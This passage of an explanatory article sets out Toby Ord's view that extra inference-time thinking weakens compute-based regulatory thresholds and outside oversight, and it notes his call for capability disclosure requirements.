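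Misuse is an exception, since someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs strong performance on only a few tasks and could get it by spending heavily on a weaker model. Richer users also get more capable AI. Ord notes that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version that thought the most.

The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's AI safety law sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that matches one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much thinking time. This is consistent with an estimate in the report that ten times the thinking improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times the training. By that estimate, 10,000 times the thinking is equivalent to between 3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000 times the training, so the small model would match models trained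 with about 8×10²⁵ to 10²⁸ operations, all above the EU's threshold.

The calculation assumes that the gains last through all four increases. Ord points out that they often plateau after a few, and that the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. He would therefore adjust the thresholds, but not necessarily abandon them. Regulators could set a lower threshold for models trained to think for a long time, though this would complicate the rules. They could also classify models by what they can do in tests with large thinking budgets. Monitoring big data centres would also become less effective, because companies can spread thinking across many smaller sites more easily than training.

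If developers instead use the extra thinking in training, outsiders may not see the effects. A company could let a model think at length, train a successor to answer equally well without the extra thinking, and repeat this. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. In 2025, Ord saw no sign that any lab had made the process work with language models, but QUEEN has since used a similar loop to improve at chess.

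A company might make its best model much more capable in this way without anyone outside knowing, because the EU's threshold triggers oversight only when a model enters the European market. Policymakers could then learn of a dangerous advance too late to respond. Ord therefore argues that governments should require companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.
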